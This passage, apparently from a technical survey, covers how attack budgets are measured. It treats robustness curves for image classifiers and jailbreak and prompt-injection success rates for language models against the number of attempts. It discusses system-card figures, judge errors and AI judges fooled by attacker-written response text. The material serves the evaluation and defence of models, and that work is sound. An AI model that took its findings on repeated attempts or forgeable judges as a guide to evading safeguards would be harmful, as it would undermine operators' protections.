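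Saving computation was a better reason to report a single budget in 2020 than it is now. In the tests by Scionis and colleagues, AutoAttack needed about 200 queries per image on classifiers with no robustness and up to 7,566 on the most robust. Running it at ten budgets takes up to ten times as many queries. Their own minimum-norm attacks give the whole curve with 4,000 to 12,000 queries. Testers can also stop these attacks early, because more queries can only lower a measured curve. If a new classifier's curve after 4,000 queries is below an established classifier's curve after 12,000, the tester can reject the new one. AutoAttack still has a small advantage at its own budget. Under the max-norm, it found a lower accuracy at the standard epsilon than the 12,000-query attacks on eight of the 13 classifiers that Scionis and colleagues had set aside for testing, though the average difference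 was 0.2 points.

The best argument for a fixed budget is that it specifies what the defence is supposed to withstand. A developer who trains a classifier to resist changes of up to 8/255 has made no claim about changes of 16/255. Croce and colleagues cite a critique that faulted the DEEPSEC benchmark for testing defences against attacks they were not trained for and for using excessively large perturbations. By that standard, the comparison of small CIFAR-10 networks by Risse and colleagues is partly unfair, because the MMR + AT network was trained at 2/255 but tested at 8/255. But real attackers don't limit themselves to the budget used in training, so the comparison is still useful to someone choosing a classifier to deploy.

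A fixed budget also penalizes defences with other aims. For example, RobustBench includes a classifier trained to resist a different amount of change on each image, and a ranking at one epsilon can't reflect that ability. Croce and colleagues, who created RobustBench, warn that a good result on the benchmark does not guarantee safety in real use.

### Choosing a point, a curve or an area

A single point on the curve is enough if something outside the experiment fixes the budget. For example, a malware author whose tool breaks programs after ten changes has a budget of ten, so accuracy at 50 changes doesn't matter to the defender. A single point is also enough for a first screening of many candidates, or for checking that an implementation reproduces a published result. The report should give the clean accuracy and the accuracy of an undefended classifier at the same budget alongside that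 point.

Anyone who proposes a new defence, or chooses between two classifiers without knowing what attackers can do, should plot the curve. In Biggio and colleagues' intrusion detector, the setting that was better without an attack fell behind at a poisoning share of about 1 percent. Testing only at zero would have missed this reversal, and testing only at 30 percent would not have shown where it occurred. The horizontal axis should extend until accuracy reaches zero, as a check on the attack, with one mark at the epsilon used in training and another at the largest change that plausibly preserves the true class. Results beyond the second mark should not influence the choice.

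The area under the curve is useful when a program has to compare thousands of settings by a single number, as when Demontis and colleagues tuned the weight limits of their malware detector. The designer should choose the largest budget to include before seeing the results. Dividing the area by that budget gives the expected accuracy against an attacker whose budget is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and that maximum. Few attackers are like that, so a designer who thinks most will stop at small changes can give those budgets more weight in the average.

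## Curves for language models: success against the number of attempts

Researchers who test image classifiers could settle on 8/255 as a standard limit on pixel changes. Tests of language models have no such standard, because there is no accepted distance between two texts. Counting changed words is a poor measure, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and a good paraphrase can replace every word without changing it. The attacker may also have no original text to stay close to, since someone who wants a harmful answer can write any prompt.

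These tests start from a list of goals instead. In a jailbreak test, each goal is to get an answer to a harmful request that the model should refuse. In a prompt injection test, the attacker hides an instruction in something the model reads while working for a user, such as an email, and the goal is to make the model follow it. A judge (a person, a simple rule or another language model) decides whether each attempt succeeded. The attack success rate is the share of goals that the attacker reaches, so its curve rises with the number of attempts allowed, like the curves for PDF detectors.

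The attacker's budget can be the number of attempts at each goal, the number of queries to the model, the amount of computation, or the share of the input that the attacker writes. Attempts are easy to count, and an operator can limit them.

### Repeating an attack

Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability p. The probability of at least one success within K attempts is

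1 − (1 − p)^K.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 1 percent for one attempt, 60 percent for 90 and 98 percent for 400. The attack's chance of success per attempt is the same in all three cases. An attack success rate reported without the number of attempts is therefore as hard to interpret as robust accuracy reported without epsilon.

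Real curves rise more slowly, because some requests are much harder for the attacker than others. For example, an attempt might have a 2 percent chance of success on half of the requests and no chance on the other half.

| Attempts per request | 1 | 90 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 1% chance | 1% | 60% | 98% |
| Half have a 2% chance, half have none | 1% | 42% | 50% |

The average chance of success is 1 percent in both rows. In the second row, later attempts mostly go to requests that have already succeeded or never will. Any variation in this chance between requests lowers the curve in the same way for every number of attempts above one.

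The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by security firm Gray Swan. Attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, the rates would be 38 percent with ten attempts and 99 percent with 100.

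### Figures in system cards

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the new model published in July 2026, includes prompt injection tests in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each scenario. The table shows results for models using extended thinking (reasoning at length before they act), without additional safeguards. The last column shows how many scenarios the attacker would be expected to break if every attempt had the same chance of success.

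| Setting and model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Expected with a fixed chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 40 |
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 14 |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 |

About 15 of the 2,800 computer-use attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, all in the same scenario. The success rate in that scenario was about 7.5 percent per attempt, while all 200 attempts failed in each of the other 13, so the overall average of 0.54 percent doesn't reflect the rate in any scenario.

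The more robust of two settings can also change with the number of attempts. A single computer-use attempt against Opus 4.8 succeeded slightly less often without extended thinking (6.21 percent) than with it (7.14 percent), but over 200 attempts the attacker broke nine of the 14 scenarios without extended thinking and seven with it. With so few scenarios, the difference between nine and seven could easily be chance.

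Anthropic also reports a benchmark built from attacks that people submitted to a public competition. It covers 28 scenarios and uses 1,130 attacks, selected because they worked on several models.

| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

An attacker was more likely to succeed with one attempt on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than with 15 on Opus 5. But Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and other developers' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards. The benchmark also uses a fixed set of attacks, and Anthropic warns that a model can resist known attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 listed Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on this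 benchmark.

The benchmark replaced an older one on which recent Claude models had all scored at or near the maximum. Only a harder test could distinguish these models, as with the eight spam filters that had the same AUC10% before an attack.

A curve also applies only to the setting in which it was measured. VentureBeat reports, citing Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, that all 200 prompt injection attempts in a coding environment failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the attack success rate was 17.8 percent for one attempt and 78.6 percent for 200 attempts. With safeguards, the rate for 200 attempts was 57.1 percent. Few developers publish such figures. In a mid-2026 comparison of four developers by VentureBeat, only Anthropic reported prompt injection results at several attempt counts. OpenAI gave a single score, and Google and Meta gave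 no breakdown by number of attempts.

The tests with 200 attempts probably overstate what most real attackers could do. Anthropic points out that its simulated attacker can practise on the test scenarios, whereas a real one usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with every attempt.

### Predicting the curve from a small sample

Running thousands of attempts at every request takes a lot of compute. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict the attack success rate at 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts per request. They assume that the chance of an attempt succeeding varies across requests according to a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β. A small α means that many requests have a chance close to zero.

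Under this assumption, the share of requests that the attacker has not yet reached shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where N is the number of attempts. The tester estimates α from the number of successes on each request, then extends the curve from the success rate measured at n attempts:

success at N = 1 − (1 − success at n) × (n/N)^α.

If the attacker succeeds on 80 percent of requests within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the predicted success rate at 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.2 × 0.1^0.4, or 92 percent.

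A simpler method estimates each request's chance of success as the share of its attempts that succeeded, then applies the fixed-chance formula to each request separately. It fails when successes are rare. A request with a 1 in 500 chance has an 82 percent probability of producing no successes in 100 attempts, in which case the method estimates its chance as zero. Yet an attacker would have an 86 percent probability of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

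Feng and colleagues tested both methods on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection. They combined three automated attack methods, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini) and two AI judges. For each of the 12 combinations, they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true curve, then drew 100 of them as the tester's sample. The new method's predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average and the simple method's by 12.04. At worst, the new method predicted 82.5 percent instead of 88.6. Most of its errors were underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates in a safety test.

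The ranking of attacks depended on the budget here too. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method did worse than another with a single attempt but had overtaken it by 15 attempts.

The beta distribution fitted the data in nine of the 12 combinations. In some of the others, too many requests succeeded almost always or almost never. Assuming a beta distribution also implies that the attacker eventually succeeds on every request. Feng and colleagues offer a version with a share of unbreakable requests, but 100 attempts are too few to reliably distinguish a request with no chance of success from one with a chance of 1 in 10,000. Predictions far beyond 1,000 attempts therefore depend mostly on the assumed distribution. The method treats attempts as independent, so it does not describe an attacker who learns from failures.

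The formula also works in reverse. Budget@τ is the predicted number of attempts needed to reach a success rate τ:

N = n × ((1 − success at n) / (1 − τ))^(1/α).

Lowd and Meek read their curve the same way when they counted the words needed to get half of the blocked spam through. If an attacker succeeds on 92 percent of requests within 200 attempts, reaching 95 percent takes about 650 attempts when α is 0.4 and about 360 when α is 0.8. Feng and colleagues write that risk grows quickly when α is small, but their formula implies that it grows slowly. In the three cases they report with τ at 95 percent and 200 attempts per request, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

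A tester with a limited number of attempts should spread them over many requests. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, Feng and colleagues got the most precise estimate of α from about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests.

### A curve that rises because of the judge

The tester of an image classifier knows the correct label and can see whether an attack worked, but a judge has to read a language model's answers, and its mistakes accumulate with the attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly counts 1 percent of failures as successes, independently each time. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that after 50 attempts at each goal, it would report success on 39.5 percent of goals even if the attacker had reached none. An attack with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt would produce exactly the same curve, so the curve's shape can't show that the successes are false.

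Nguyen and colleagues also measured how much the success rate depends on the judging method. They sent each of 50 harmful requests, unchanged, to Llama 2-7B 100 times. With one response per request, the success rate was 0 percent under all three judging methods. With 100 responses, it was 100 percent under a rule that looks for phrases typical of refusals, 80 percent under a trained classifier, and 50 percent under a language model following written criteria. Some of the responses that the rule counted as successes were incoherent. One researcher's informal reading put the rate at 42 percent, so much of the rise was probably real, but the rule's figure was more than twice as high. These experiments cover one small, older model, and nobody has validated the judges on this task.

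Failed attempts that the judge counts as successes matter most for robust models. If 0.2 percent of attempts succeed and the judge marks 1 percent of the failures as successes, about five of every six reported successes are false. Missing real successes does less harm. A judge that misses half of them roughly doubles the number of attempts needed to reach a given point on the curve.

Testers can check apparent successes again. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which tested Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests, used three judge models to re-grade every apparent success. If each judge independently misgraded 1 percent of failures as successes, all three would misgrade the same failure only once in a million. Real judges are likely to make the same errors on misleading answers, so this will probably happen more often. In prompt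 injection tests, a program can often check whether the forbidden action took place, as in Anthropic's tests of models that use a web browser.

### Curves for AI judges

A program's check is reliable only if the attacker can't write what the program reads. *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (Fujiyama and Shamim, 2026) studies tools that test web services for vulnerabilities. In these tools, a fixed rule or an AI judge reads the service's response and decides whether a vulnerability is real, so someone who controls part of the response can try to make the tool confirm a vulnerability that doesn't exist.

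Fujiyama and Shamim's attack budget is the share of the response that the attacker may write. They plotted the rate of false confirmations at 13 budgets, using 147 responses that every judge had rejected without an attack. They summarized each curve with two numbers. The first is the area under the curve divided by the range of budgets, which is 0 for a judge that is never fooled and 1 for one that is always fooled. The second, the breakpoint, is the smallest budget at which the rate has climbed at least halfway from its lowest to its highest value. The table shows the rule and six of the eight AI judges.

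| Judge | Area | Total rise (points) | Breakpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.980 | 100 | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.372 | 84 | 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.332 | 68 | 50% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.293 | 45 | 10% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.199 | 54 | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.090 | 22 | 60% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 0.000 | 1 | none |

The fixed rule breaks when the attacker writes about six characters of a typical response, compared with 157 for the median judge with a breakpoint. Each breakpoint depends on the judge's own range, so it doesn't show how badly the judge fails. Gemma has the earliest breakpoint of the AI judges, but Llama has the largest area and ends up being fooled far more often.

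DeepSeek's flat, near-zero curve doesn't show that the model is immune, because the simulated attacker only chose from a fixed list of texts. When Fujiyama and Shamim searched adaptively for the shortest text that would fool each judge, DeepSeek failed on eight of 12 responses. The median text was 79 characters long, about a quarter of a typical response. Each point on these curves is therefore a lower bound on the attacker's success, just as measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value.

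A stricter rule, which accepted evidence outside the attacker's control or required two separate signals, stayed at zero for every budget, but it confirmed only 18 percent of the 39 findings that the original rule confirmed. All eight judges were open models of at most 16 billion parameters, and 84 percent of the evidence came from one application, so the ranking may not hold for larger models or other services.

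### Putting a price on attempts

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, fold the number of attempts into the success rate, because every extra call to a model gives its operator another chance to notice the attack. A failed attack scores 0, and a successful one scores

1 − c × (K/N)²,

where K is the number of calls after the first, N is the maximum, and c is the size of the penalty, which they set to 0.2. A success on the first call counts 1, one halfway through the budget 0.95, and one at the very end 0.8. The cost-aware success rate is the average score.

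In their tests on three small models, the new score lowered one attack's success rate from 60 to 48 percent, from 31 to 24.8 and from 17 to 13.6. Each is exactly a fifth lower because that attack always used its full budget, so the new score adds no information to the old one. A score of 48 percent could also mean that 48 percent of attacks succeeded immediately. A success-versus-budget curve, which Nguyen and colleagues recommend, distinguishes these cases and does not require choosing c.

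The number of calls does not measure all of the attacker's effort. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures the budget in computation, and finds that larger models take much more computation to attack with gradient methods but are little better protected against ready-made prompts, which need little computation.

### What failed attempts can't establish

An attempt curve can never fall as the budget grows, so a drop still indicates an error. Testers can also check that a classifier's accuracy reaches zero at an unlimited epsilon, but attempt curves have no equivalent check, because a model might refuse some requests however often the attacker tries.

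Unlike randomized smoothing, attempt curves also provide no guarantee against attacks nobody has tried. If 6,000 independent attempts all fail, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the chance of success per attempt is below about 0.05 percent. But this bound applies only to attempts of the same kind, not to those of an attacker with a better method. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, made this point about a model that had withstood 6,000 attempts, and advised against using such systems where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.
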